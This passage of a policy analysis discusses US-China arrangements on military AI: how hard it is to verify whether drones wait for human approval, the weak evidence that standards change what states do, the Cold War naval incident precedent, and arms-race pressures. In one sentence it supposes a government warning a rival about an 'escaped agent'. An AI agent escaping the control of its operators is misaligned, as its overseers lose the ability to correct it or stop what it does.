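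Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that the governments have not explained how the arrangement will work. Monitoring would be difficult even with a detailed treaty. A software setting may determine whether a drone waits for human approval before attacking, and an outside observer could not tell which setting the owner had chosen. Even if an inspector checked the setting, the owner could change it afterwards.

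### Evidence that states have changed their behaviour

There is no well-documented case of a major power delaying, altering or abandoning a military AI system because of a technical standard. This is only weak evidence that standards have no such effect, because AI standards are new and armies rarely explain why they cancel a weapon. But it means the argument that standards promote stability still rests mostly on reasoning and on evidence from older technologies.

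The evidence for incident agreements is better. The American and Soviet navies kept meeting under their agreement through bad periods of the Cold War, and officers on both sides credited it with reducing dangerous encounters. Relations were improving when the two governments signed it, so some of the reduction might have happened anyway. The agreement's clearest achievement is that captains had, and used, common signals and a place to take complaints.

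The 2026 dialogue has changed how American and Chinese officials communicate, but it has had no visible effect yet on what their armed forces build. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, five days after the White House announced the incident channel. The command breaks no known promise, since humans could still approve its major operations, but the dialogue did not stop the United States from expanding its use of military AI.

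Trump said before the September summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). In November he told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". In Armstrong's model, this is high enmity, which leaves a leader little room for caution. A government with that view may still warn a rival about an escaped agent, because doing so would barely weaken its position in the race. It has much less reason to accept a common standard that would slow its most advanced projects.
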